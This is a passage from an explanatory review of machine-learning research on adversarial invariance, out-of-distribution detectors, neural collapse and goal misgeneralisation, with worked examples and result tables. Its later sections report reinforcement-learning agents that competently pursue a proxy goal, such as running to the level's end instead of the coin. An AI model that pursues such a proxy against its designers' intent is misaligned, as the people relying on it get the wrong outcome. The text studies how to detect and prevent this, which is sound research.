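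People might have personal quirks of the same kind. Nobody can test this as they would in a network, because making a metamer requires complete access to the system's activations. Feather and colleagues think such quirks are unlikely to explain the gap, because changes to training and design greatly reduced them in networks, which shows that a recognition system doesn't need them. That argument is indirect, since it doesn't show that human brains lack them.

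### Changes that people notice and a model ignores

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues looked for inputs that people would place in another class while the model's output stayed the same, whereas a metamer search doesn't try to make an image look like anything else. They call these inputs invariance-based adversarial examples. Such examples show that the model lacks a boundary where people see a difference, while ordinary adversarial examples show that it has a boundary where people see none.

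"Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability" (Jacobsen et al., 2019) describes an image classifier that can run backwards. Its last layer has as many numbers as the input, but only 1,000 of them, one per class, affect the decision. The researchers combined the 1,000 numbers from one photograph with the rest from another, and ran the network backwards to get an image. The image looked like the second photograph, but the classifier gave it exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as the first. A separate search produced images with a similar mismatch for an ordinary network, ResNet-152.

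Jacobsen and colleagues trace the problem partly to cross-entropy loss, which rewards a network for predicting the label, whether or not it uses every relevant cue. If texture alone predicts the label well in training, also learning shape barely reduces the loss. Similarly, the robot at the crossing had seen green lights only beside blue walls, so it could earn full reward without looking at the light.

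Adversarial training can make this failure worse. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example. An input's true class is determined by the sign of one number, which is always 0.5 or −0.5. A second number, 1 or −1, has the same sign as the first in 95% of the training data but has almost nothing to do with the class elsewhere. If an attacker may change each number by up to 0.6, the first can fall from 0.5 to −0.1, reversing its sign, while the second can only fall from 1 to 0.4. Training against such attacks therefore favours a network that relies on the second number. That network ignores the reversal in the first number, although it changes the true class.

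The problem arises whenever the permitted changes are large enough to alter what people see. A single limit on size can't separate meaningful changes from meaningless ones, because a small change in the right place can turn a 3 into a 5, while a larger one spread over the whole image may leave it a 3.

To test this on MNIST digits, Tramèr and colleagues wrote a program that finds a similar digit from another class and copies parts of it into the image. They also altered some digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results. The program altered about 26 pixels on average, and this changed the label people gave to 55 of 100 digits. The table shows how often networks gave the new label when people did.

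| Images | Ordinary network | Five networks built to resist small changes |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered digits | 99% | 99% |
| Changes to a few pixels | 80% | 27–58% |
| Changes of up to 0.4 in brightness | 51% | 8–27% |

Some of these changes were larger than a particular defence was designed to resist, but the same pattern appeared with changes within the intended limit. One network was proven to keep the correct label on at least 87% of test digits under any brightness change of up to 0.4. On 50 digits that the researchers altered by hand within that limit, it agreed with people only 12% of the time. The proof was still valid, but it only guaranteed that the network would keep the original label, which was often wrong after the digit had been altered.

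Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which networks could resist such large changes. The limits commonly used for photographs are much smaller, so the effect may be weaker there. But *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023) found that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 was less sensitive than an ordinary one, even to changes much larger than those used in its training.

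This test measures something different from the one that found adversarial training makes metamers easier to recognise, so the two findings need not conflict. Metamers match a whole layer of activations, while the digits only had to keep the same final label within a limited change. Tramèr and colleagues point out that a network can keep a label after it should have changed, even if its internal layers respond to the change.

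### Whether human categories are the right standard

Muttenthaler and colleagues found that people agreed with the majority only 62% of the time on broadly different categories, so treating the majority's answer as "the human answer" often hides a lot of disagreement. They also note that judgements may differ between cultures, that people make mistakes, and that matching human judgements perfectly may not always be desirable.

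Categories also depend on purpose. In the ratings that Shani and colleagues used, an orange is a typical fruit and a squash is a poor example. That suits a cook, but to a botanist both are equally fruits, so a model that treated them alike would score lower for missing a distinction that botany doesn't make.

A system may do its task better with categories that people don't share. For example, Ilyas and colleagues found fragile patterns in photographs, and a network that ignored them would be somewhat less accurate. In other cases, human categories help. After Muttenthaler and colleagues retrained their models, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 tests where a classifier had to learn each class from a single example.

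The case for a human standard is strongest when people set a system's goal in words. Someone who asks a household robot to wash the clothes on the floor relies on it to apply the word "clothes" to roughly the same things they would. The robot can identify a shirt by its shape or by a pattern in the weave that people can't see, as long as it picks up the shirts and leaves the cat. Its boundary for the category named in the instruction has to match the person's, most closely where a mistake would do the most harm. An average similarity score doesn't measure this because it gives every pair of items the same weight.

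Models can also agree with people on ordinary items while drawing very different boundaries. All six networks in the digit experiment labelled 99% of unaltered digits correctly, and only the altered ones showed how much the networks differed from people and from one another. If one item in 100 is unusual and a model gets only the unusual items wrong, it still agrees with people 99% of the time.

Doubtful cases need separate tests, because people may not agree on them. A dress is clearly clothing, but a Band-Aid is a borderline case in the ratings from the 1970s. Forced choices hide this doubt, since a participant who has to pick one of 16 categories can't answer "none of these". These studies also mostly use objects, digits and everyday words. Instructions to an agent often depend on less concrete categories, such as "finished", "urgent" or "with permission", and a model that sorts birds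 and furniture as people do may still apply those categories differently.

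## Tests of classifiers on unfamiliar inputs

A classifier with a fixed list of labels has no "none of these" option, so a classifier for cats and dogs will label a photograph of a lorry as one or the other. To reject the lorry, the classifier needs another boundary that separates inputs that resemble the training data from inputs that don't. Training on cats and dogs doesn't determine where this boundary lies, because all the examples are on the same side of it.

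### Confidence far from the training data

A simple method rejects any input that the network classifies with low confidence. This works only if confidence falls as inputs become less familiar, but confidence can rise instead. With two classes, a network usually turns the gap between their scores into a confidence of 1/(1 + e^(−gap)). If the gap for an input x is 2x, confidence is 0.88 at x = 1 and within about two billionths of 1 at x = 10.

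For the two bell curves discussed earlier, with means of −1 and 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the correct gap is 2x. An input at x = 10 is nine standard deviations from the nearer mean, so neither class is likely to produce it. But the second class is far more likely to produce it than the first, and the classifier's confidence depends only on this comparison.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that networks of rectified linear units almost always give high-confidence predictions on inputs far enough from the training data. An input that keeps moving in one direction eventually stays in one region where the network is linear, and from then on each score changes at a constant rate. Suppose that at distance t the cat score is 3t + 5 and the dog score is t + 40. "Dog" leads by 15 at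 t = 10, but "cat" leads by 165 at t = 100, and its lead keeps growing. The exceptions are directions in which two scores tie for the fastest growth.

An image can't be arbitrarily far from the training data, because every pixel value must stay between black and full brightness. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that confidence on images therefore can't become arbitrarily high. Hein and colleagues also found that a method similar to adversarial training greatly reduced confidence far from the data without lowering the classifier's accuracy. Scaling the final representation to a fixed length also limits the scores, however distant the input.

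More recent measurements show that a classifier's confidence doesn't depend only on how strange an image looks. In *Breaking Semantic Hegemony*, Peng, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested a network trained on CIFAR-100. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 86.1% of texture images, but only 2.8% of handwritten digits, which look nothing like the training photographs.

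### Familiar features in new combinations

The lorry is unfamiliar because it belongs to a new class. A photo of a cow on a beach can be unfamiliar even if the training images include many cows and many beaches, as long as none show the two together. "Cow" is still one of the network's classes, so the network should classify the photo rather than reject it.

Such inputs expose shortcut learning, in which the decision boundary follows a cue that merely accompanied the label in training. Suppose every cow in the training data stands on grass and every camel on sand. The network has a noisy reading of the animal's shape, which averages 1 for cows and −1 for camels with a standard deviation of 1. Its reading of the background averages 1 for grass and −1 for sand, with a standard deviation of only 0.5. If the errors in the two readings are independent, the most accurate rule for the training data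 is to answer "cow" when

2 × shape + 8 × background > 0

This rule gives the background four times the weight of the shape because the background is easier to read.

| Rule | Cows on grass | Cows on sand |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and background | 98.7% correct | 9% correct |
| Shape alone | 84% correct | 84% correct |

A typical cow on sand has readings of 1 and −1, which give a total of −6 and a confidence of 99.8% in "camel". More training images of the same kind wouldn't help, since the rule is already the best one for those images. An ordinary test set wouldn't reveal the problem if its cows also stood on grass.

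Testing for a shortcut requires images that separate the cues, such as the earlier picture of a cat with elephant skin. Agents can also learn shortcuts, and then competently follow the wrong cue in a new environment.

### How detectors of unfamiliar inputs work

A detector gives each input a familiarity score and rejects inputs that score below a threshold. Many detectors work on an existing classifier without retraining it, and they use three main kinds of information: the classifier's outputs, the position of the input's representation, and the length of that representation.

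The simplest output-based detector uses the highest class probability. That probability doesn't reflect the overall size of the scores, so scores of 10 and 8 give the same confidence, 0.88, as scores of 2 and 0. The energy score does reflect it. It is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the scores, which is 10.1 in the first case and 2.1 in the second. Detectors that use it treat a larger value as a sign that the input is familiar.

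Distance-based detectors measure how far a representation is from the nearest class mean. Most use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures each difference relative to the usual spread in that direction. For directions that vary independently, it is

distance² = sum of (difference from the mean / standard deviation)²

This distance does not reliably detect shortcuts. The cow on sand differs from the average camel by two standard deviations in shape and not at all in background, so its distance is 2. About 14% of real camels on sand are further from the average than that. A detector that accepts 95% of familiar animals would have a threshold of about 2.45, so it would accept the cow as an ordinary camel.

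An unusual feature norm, the length of an input's representation, can also show that the input is unfamiliar. *BootOOD* (2025) explains that this is because neural collapse makes the length consistent across classes.

Researchers often score detectors by AUROC, the chance that a random familiar input scores above a random unfamiliar one. Another common measure is FPR95, the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs. A detector with a high AUROC can still accept many unfamiliar inputs. If both groups' scores follow bell curves with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to an FPR95 of about 25%.

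Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, compared detectors on three networks trained on ImageNet. The miss rate averaged 66.4% for the highest probability and 62.9% for Mahalanobis distance. Scaling each representation to length 1 before measuring its distance lowered the miss rate for Mahalanobis distance to 47.4%. Kim and Yoon's own method had the lowest average in the main comparison, 44.7%. If a classifier with this detector received 10,000 inputs, of which 100 were unfamiliar, the detector would catch about 55 of the unfamiliar inputs but also reject 495 familiar ones, so about nine in ten rejections would be false alarms.

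An average also hides large differences between kinds of unfamiliar image. The table shows miss rates from Peng and colleagues for the CIFAR-100 network. The "nearest neighbours" method uses the distance to nearby training examples instead of to class means.

| Detector | Handwritten digits | House numbers | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 2.8% | 84.8% | 86.1% |
| Energy | 0.01% | 87.2% | 85.3% |
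| Mahalanobis distance | 100% | 44.3% | 42.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 31.3% | 42.1% | 41.0% |

The energy score caught almost every handwritten digit, while Mahalanobis distance caught none. For house numbers and textures, the order was reversed.

### Matching the detector to the network

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, tested whether such differences follow a pattern. They compared 22 detectors on two kinds of network: VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, and a vision transformer fine-tuned after general pretraining. They trained each network on one of four sets of small images. They used CLIP, a separate model that links pictures with text, to sort the unfamiliar datasets into near, middle and far from the training data. They then used rank tests to find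 groups of leading detectors that were statistically tied.

Simple probability scores were best at finding ordinary mistakes on familiar images. The best method for detecting unfamiliar images depended on the network and on how much the images differed from familiar ones. In VGG-13, the energy score and the highest raw score did best on the datasets most similar to the familiar images. Methods that use the geometry of the representation, including an estimate of its distance to the decision boundary, were more competitive on less similar datasets. In the vision transformer, most of the best methods measured how poorly a few main directions reconstruct the representation.

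The two kinds of network also differed in their degree of neural collapse. On a measure that is close to zero when the readout's weights line up with the class means, VGG-13 scored 0.03 to 0.13 and the transformer 0.85 to 1.27. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trained a model on eight such measures from VGG-13 to predict which detectors would do well, then applied it to another convolutional network, ResNet-18. For each network, they used the model to select about eight of the 22 detectors without using any unfamiliar images. They then measured "regret", the difference in error between the best detector on this list and the best of all 22. Average regret was 55% to 80% lower than with the best single detector.

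Part of that gain comes from listing eight detectors, which makes it more likely that at least one is good. Random lists of eight cut regret by about 30% on near datasets, 61% on middle ones and 44% on far ones. The collapse measures therefore added useful information, but less than the total gain suggests. A user would still have to choose a detector from the list. On 47 ImageNet models and on fine-tuned transformers, the predictor did about as well as a random list.

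### Whether neural collapse helps detection

Neural collapse could make unfamiliar inputs easier or harder to detect. Tight clusters leave more empty space between classes, where an unfamiliar input would stand out. But collapse removes differences that could help identify such an input.

Kim and Yoon's detector uses the tight clusters. For the three collapsed class means described earlier, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), a familiar input at the first mean has squared distances of 0, 3 and 3. An unfamiliar input at (0, 0) has squared distances of 1, 1 and 1. The variance of these distances is 2 for the familiar input and 0 for the unfamiliar one, so Kim and Yoon add a multiple of the variance to the familiarity score. On ImageNet, this raised AUROC from 87.75% to 88.64%. The variance alone reached only 59.91%, not much better than guessing, so it is useful only as a small supplement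 to distance.

Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, discouraged collapse in most of the network and added two layers with fixed weights that encourage tight, evenly spaced classes. They trained on 100 ImageNet classes and tested detection with the energy score on eight other datasets. The average miss rate fell from 94.9% to 65.1% in VGG17 and from 97.4% to 69.7% in ResNet-18. The layers with more collapse were worse for learning new classes. In VGG17, a new classifier built on them misclassified 66.4% of images, compared with 41.9% for one built on the layers with less collapse.

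These comparisons change several parts of the design at once. Narrower tests in VGG17 support the idea that collapse helps detection. Fixing the weights of the added layers instead of training them strengthened collapse and lowered the miss rate from 74.0% to 65.1%. But tighter classes didn't always go with better detection. With one added layer instead of two, the classes were slightly tighter but less evenly spaced, and the miss rate was 87.4%. In a small vision transformer, the full method improved detection even though the classes became looser.

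Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, found that clustering representations more tightly by class made unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. He trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without CenterLoss, a loss term that pulls each representation towards its class centre. His detector, which combined Mahalanobis distance with two other signals, had an average AUROC of 0.9366 with CenterLoss and 0.9483 without it.

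This difference of 0.0117 is small and comes from one training run of each version. Five runs with CenterLoss had a standard deviation of 0.0085. Two of Ray's three tests used house numbers and random noise, which he also used to train the last stage of the detector. The third used CIFAR-100 classes that were new to the detector, and there the gap was clearer, at 0.8955 against 0.9079. The CenterLoss runs varied by only 0.0039 on this test, but Ray didn't measure the variation without CenterLoss.

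*Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason why collapse might do more harm when all the training images are of one kind, such as tissue slides or satellite photographs. Suppose a network for tissue slides has one coordinate that separates slides from everything else. Every slide has nearly the same value there, so the coordinate doesn't help tell tissue types apart, and training shrinks it. A street scene that differed from the slides by 5 in this coordinate before training might differ by 0.05 afterward. If the street scene matches a tissue type in the other coordinates, ordinary distance will barely distinguish it from that tissue type.

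Rescaling can recover the difference if the slides vary even less. If their standard deviation is 0.01, the street scene is still five standard deviations away. But Mahalanobis detectors often add a small constant to each variance to avoid dividing by a number close to zero. Adding 0.01 to this variance of 0.0001 reduces the distance from 5 to about 0.5, so the detector again treats the street scene as familiar.

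Two groups, Peng et al. and Yang et al., tried to recover the lost information. Peng et al. split the representation into its main directions and the rest, measured nearest-neighbour distance separately in each part, and rescaled the results. For the CIFAR-100 network, this lowered the miss rate on handwritten digits from 31.3% to 2.3%, although the energy score already missed almost none. On ImageNet, the average miss rate fell only from 57.1% to 54.6%, and the miss rate rose on two of the seven datasets.

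Yang and colleagues instead changed the training. They took information from DINOv2, a model trained on varied images, removed the part that separates the classes, and trained the network to reproduce the rest. Across eight datasets that each contain one kind of image, this lowered the miss rate of Mahalanobis distance on images of other kinds by 11.6 percentage points. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of collapse, because the network also learned from a much more broadly trained model. DINOv2 itself missed 1.1% of images of other kinds but 81.2% of images from new classes of the same kind, so neither broad training nor class training alone was enough to detect both.

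The results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Harun and colleagues encouraged even spacing between classes as well as tight clusters, trained on varied images and used the energy score. Ray's CenterLoss only tightened the clusters, and his detector relied partly on the spread that CenterLoss reduces. Yang and colleagues studied training data that doesn't require a network to preserve the features that distinguish other kinds of image. Collapse probably helps detection when unfamiliar inputs land between well-spaced classes, and harms it when the collapse removes the directions in which those inputs differ from familiar ones.

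This explanation fits Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's finding that the best detector changes with the degree of collapse. But that finding is a correlation, and they leave a causal test for future work. Such a test would need to vary collapse in otherwise identical networks and apply the same detectors to the same unfamiliar images.

### Shifts that nobody anticipated

A benchmark may contain thousands of unfamiliar images but only a few kinds of unfamiliarity. Adding more photographs of textures makes the estimated miss rate for textures more precise, but adds little information about the miss rate for other kinds, such as images taken through a cracked lens. In the results from Peng and colleagues, the energy score's miss rate ranged from 0.01% to 87.2% across seven datasets, so its average of 50.6% is a poor predictor of its miss rate on an eighth.

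The ranking of the detectors can depend on which datasets the benchmark includes. Across all seven datasets, the energy score had a lower average miss rate than Mahalanobis distance, 50.6% against 66.4%. Without the two datasets of handwritten characters, Mahalanobis distance had the lower average, 53.0% against 70.6%. These averages are calculated from the figures for each dataset.

Developers can also make a benchmark less informative by using its shifts to tune the detector. Ray did this with house numbers, although he trained and tested on different images. Kim and Yoon chose the weight of their variance term using a separate sample from one of their five test datasets. Holding back a whole kind of shift, as Ray did with CIFAR-100, better tests how a detector handles something new, but the researcher still has to think of that kind in advance.

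Sorting shifts by distance doesn't remove this limit. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier warn that CLIP's distances may not match the changes that make a classifier fail, and may be less reliable for small differences, such as a scratch on a familiar machine part. Their study covers only image classification, and they caution that its results may not apply to gradual changes over time.

A benchmark can show that a detector has a blind spot. It can also estimate the miss rate for the kinds of input it samples, but not for all possible shifts, because nobody has a representative sample of them. Developers can learn more after deployment by checking a random sample of the inputs that the detector accepted, since these include its misses. At a miss rate of 45%, the classifier in the earlier example would accept about 9,450 inputs, 45 of them unfamiliar, so a random check of 200 accepted inputs would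 find about one on average.

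## Training experiments on which objects an agent pursues

Suppose developers reward an agent for reaching red crosses, and train it only in mazes that contain one red cross and no other object. The agent may learn to pursue red things, crosses, or only things that are both. Following any of these rules earns full reward in training, just as sorting crossings by wall colour did for the robot whose green lights always stood beside blue walls. Outside training, the kind of shortcut that makes a classifier mislabel an image can lead an agent to navigate skilfully to the wrong object.

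| What the agent pursues | Red cross | Red diamond | Blue cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red things | yes | yes | no |
| Crosses | yes | no | yes |
| Red crosses only | yes | no | no |

A maze with a red diamond and a blue cross distinguishes the first two rules, because an agent that pursues red things goes to the diamond and one that pursues crosses goes to the cross. An agent that pursues only red crosses has no reason to approach either object.

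### When training can't tell two goals apart

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) calls this situation goal-environment ambiguity. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if both have exactly the same optimal policies under every condition that occurs in training. In a maze with only a red cross, the shortest route to the cross is optimal for all three rules.

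Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that fitted its training environments but was not the intended one. Formally, the agent must act optimally for the intended goal in training, act optimally for some other goal under new conditions, and do very badly there on the intended goal. The second condition excludes agents that become incompetent and bump into walls. The third depends on what the designers wanted, so going to the red diamond is misgeneralisation if they wanted the agent to pursue crosses, but not if they wanted it to pursue red things.

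Friedl and colleagues prove that if training is ambiguous between the intended goal and a very different one, a method that can return any agent that performs optimally in training may return one that misgeneralises. This is because an agent that pursues the other goal also performs optimally in training. The result doesn't establish how likely misgeneralisation is. Real training methods favour some rules over others, and only experiments can show which ones.

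### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first explicit demonstrations of the problem. One used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past monsters and lava to collect a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so getting the coin and reaching the end earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

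An agent that ignores the coin can still pick it up, because the coin often lies in its path. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper, reports that a standard trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Without the baseline, a success rate of almost 60% would have looked like evidence that the agent was usually pursuing the coin. The paper suggests that the 3.63-point difference may reflect only the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. The 2021 preprint of *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* used an invisible coin to estimate how often an agent would hit the coin by accident. Agents missed the visible coin somewhat less often than the invisible one, so the visible coin may have attracted them slightly.

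More varied training fixed the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment and also trained an agent with coins scattered over the last 20% of each level. The agent then collected coins anywhere in the level, although it had never seen one in the first 80% during training. Training didn't have to cover every position as long as it broke the link between the coin and the end of the level.

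### Colour, shape and the random seed

Di Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave them a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents usually chose the gem, which suggests they had learned to follow colour rather than shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in this test. The software shrank each image before the agent received it, and this erased the line about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. They therefore built a simpler maze in which both objects were always visible. Training one agent there took 40 minutes instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents.

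Most of the first 100 agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when the researchers made the test line green, many agents preferred the line, while others chose the gem. The agents differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights and the mazes it trains on.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace the difference to how computers store colour. An image consists of three grids of numbers for red, green and blue, and yellow is high in both red and green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line using either the red grid or the green one. If it uses the red grid, a green line is almost invisible to it and the yellow gem stands out. If it uses the green grid, it can see both objects, and the researchers think these are the agents that chose the line.

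A test of this idea used agents trained on plain black backgrounds. An agent's choice between a green line and a red line accounted for 56% of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line. The colour grid therefore matters, but it doesn't explain all of the variation. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape as well.

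One of 512 agents trained to reach a white line navigated well but strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A developer who trained only a few agents would probably never have seen this behaviour.

### The preferences of 298 maze agents

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied how an agent's whole training history affects what it pursues. The agent moved through mazes on an 8 by 8 grid, with walls on about a fifth of the squares, and saw each maze as a small colour image. It earned 1 point for reaching the goal object and lost 0.1 points for each move that didn't reach it, with a limit of 200 moves.

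The goal objects came in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring), which makes 12 combinations. Brown and Young trained one agent on each. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy on one of the eight red or black objects, which added 96 agents, for a total of 108. Another 190 agents trained with distractors, objects that had no effect on the reward.

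Each test maze contained two objects. With one extra colour and two extra shapes, there were 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with every pair, and the researchers recorded which object, if either, it reached first.

They then checked whether a single score for each object could summarise an agent's choices. The probability of choosing the higher-scoring of two objects is 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), where the gap is the difference between their scores. The same formula gives a two-class classifier's confidence. A gap of 0 gives a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. If object A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A should therefore beat C 88% of the time. No set of scores would fit an agent that usually chose A over B, B over C and C over A.

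Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The agents had never seen most of the pairs in training and had not been rewarded for choosing consistently, so their choices could have been erratic.

Shape usually influenced these choices more than colour. In a model that Brown and Young fitted to all 298 agents, the shapes had strengths of 8.9 (cross), 6.1 (ring), 6.1 (plus) and 3.5 (diamond), and the colours had strengths of 4.8 (blue), 4.5 (red) and 1.6 (black). Black may be weak because the walls were also black. Blue and red were stronger than diamond, and the agent trained on red diamonds preferred red things to diamonds, while the agent trained on red crosses preferred crosses to red things.

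This is consistent with the yellow-gem result, because the earlier mazes used different objects and colours, and yellow fills two colour grids while red, green and blue each fill one. Neither study supports a general rule that agents follow shape or colour. Brown and Young trained only one agent for each training history, so an individual agent's preferences might change with another seed. Their averages over many agents are more reliable.

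The agents with two stages of training showed three further patterns:

- Old goals persisted. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds.
- Repeated features grew stronger. If both goals were red, the agent valued red more than if only the second had been.
- Established features inhibited new ones. An agent that had already learned to pursue another red object gained much less interest in crosses from training on red crosses than a new agent did.

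### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young predict an agent's preferences without looking at its network, which has 4.8 million weights. Their method, latent policy gradients, represents the agent by ten numbers, one for each colour and shape, and simulates how training would change them. An object's score is the sum of the numbers for its colour and shape.

In the simulation, each stage of training raises the probability of reaching the goal. A bonus for unpredictability, weighted by a constant τ, keeps the goal's score from growing without limit. The two effects balance when the score reaches 1/τ. The fitted value of τ was 0.698, which gives a score of about 1.43, equivalent to reaching the goal rather than nothing 81% of the time.

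If training on one feature doesn't affect the value of another, each feature of the goal rises by

(target score − current score) × feature's strength / total strength of the goal's features

Suppose the target is 3, crosses have a strength of 2, and red and diamonds each have a strength of 1. All values start at zero. Training on red crosses then raises their score to 3 by adding 2 to the value of "cross" and 1 to the value of "red". In a later choice, a blue cross scores 2 and a red diamond scores 1, so the agent picks the cross 73% of the time.

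Now suppose the agent trains on red diamonds first. "Red" and "diamond" each rise to 1.5. When training switches to red crosses, they already score 1.5 because they are red. Of the remaining 1.5, "cross" gets 1 and "red" gets another 0.5. The table shows the final values and the effect of reversing the order.

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond | Chooses blue cross over red diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
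| Red crosses only | 1 | 2 | 0 | 73% |
| Red diamonds, then red crosses | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 8% |
| Red crosses, then red diamonds | 2 | 2 | 1 | 27% |

All three patterns appear in the second row. "Diamond" keeps its value, "red" grows stronger, and "cross" ends up at half its value in the first row. The order matters because the two goals share a feature. Without a shared feature, the second stage would start from zero whichever goal came first.

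In the full model, training on one feature can also change the value of another. For example, training on diamonds raises the predicted value of circles, which never served as goals. The model has 57 adjustable constants, shared by all 298 agents.

Brown and Young scored the predictions with a loss that is zero when the predicted frequencies of the three outcomes (first object, second object or neither) match the observed ones. They compared the full model with simpler versions. For the last column, they fitted each version only to agents with one stage of training and tested it on agents with two.

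| Prediction method | Loss, all agents | Loss, two-stage agents after one-stage fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Same, but ignoring the order of stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Same, but using only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Equal chance for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Ignoring the first stage makes the predictions much worse, which is good evidence that early training has a lasting effect. Ignoring the order makes little difference across all the agents, so order effects are real but account for little of the variation. The model is also incomplete, since scores fitted directly to each agent's choices reach a loss of 0.092.

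The full model picked the preferred object in 87.7% of clear choices. When Brown and Young left out episodes where the agent reached neither object, the figure fell to 79.0%. Some of the model's success therefore comes from predicting how often agents reach an object at all.

### Selecting levels that separate the goals

Predicting an agent's preferences doesn't correct them. The coin experiments suggest that training on levels where the two goals conflict could, but developers may not know which levels those are. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) tested a way to find such levels automatically.

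Suppose a mouse trains in 1,000 mazes, and the cheese is in the top left corner in 990 of them. A mouse that always runs to the corner earns 1 point in each of those 990 and, if it never meets the cheese by chance, 0 in the other ten. It averages 0.99, compared with 1 for a mouse that looks for the cheese. Training that stops within 0.02 of the best possible average may therefore produce the corner-runner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that ordinary training can produce an agent that misgeneralises when the share of levels that distinguish the goals is no larger than the shortfall allowed in training.

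Regret is the gap between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent earns there. The corner-runner has a regret of 0 in 990 mazes and 1 in the other ten. Minimax-regret training uses a second program to select the levels with the highest regret, and trains the agent on those. The program would select those ten mazes, so the corner-runner's average reward would fall from 0.99 to 0.

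In theory, this limits the agent's regret in every level. An ideal agent has no regret in any level, so an agent within 0.02 of the ideal has a regret of at most 0.02 even in its worst level, and an average regret of at most 0.02 in any mixture of levels it later meets. Selecting levels for high regret works better than selecting them for low reward, because a program that looked for low reward might keep selecting mazes that nobody can solve, which have a regret of zero.

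Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three simulated environments and varied the share of separating levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten.

| Environment | Intended goal | Goal that usually coincides with it | Share of separating levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese | Top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese | Dish | About 1% |
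| Keys and chests | Opening chests | Collecting keys | About 10% |

Di Langosco and colleagues found that 2% was enough in CoinRun, so the threshold depends on the task. In the corner task, every version of minimax-regret training worked at 1%, and some worked with even fewer separating levels. The best version calculated regret exactly and produced more high-regret levels by making small edits to existing ones. It was robust in all three environments at every share above zero.

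Calculating exact regret requires knowing the best possible reward in each level, which a program can work out for a small maze but not for most real tasks. The practical versions used the highest reward that any attempt at the level had earned so far. This estimate failed in the keys and chests task, where training levels usually had three keys and ten chests. The separating levels had ten keys and three chests, so an agent rarely earned a high reward there by luck. The estimate of the best reward was then too low, and so was the estimated regret. With this estimate, the version that edited levels did worse than ordinary training.

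The program also can't select levels that never come up, so when training contained no separating levels, the method worked only if its edits could create them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is correct in the separating levels. If the developers' reward is wrong in those levels, training on more of them will reinforce the wrong goal.

### Policies with boundaries that people can read

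People can look for a misplaced boundary in some agents, such as decision trees, without running any tests. A decision tree chooses an action through a series of checks, each on a single input, such as whether there is lava on the square ahead. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, explains that each check cuts the input space parallel to one of its axes. Every path through the tree therefore describes one piece of a decision region in plain terms.

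A common way to get such a tree is to train a neural network and then fit a tree to its choices, but the tree may behave differently from the network. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) trains the tree directly, so the rules people read are the ones the agent follows. The trees averaged about 50 nodes.

In the paper's small grid, the agent had to pass some lava to reach a goal square, which was always in the top right corner. The lava never moved either. The tree solved this grid every time, but its rules only made the agent follow the wall, by keeping an empty square on its left, and avoid stepping into lava. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as did agents with ordinary neural networks. The researchers then retrained the tree with random positions, and it learned to identify the goal square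 and walk into it.

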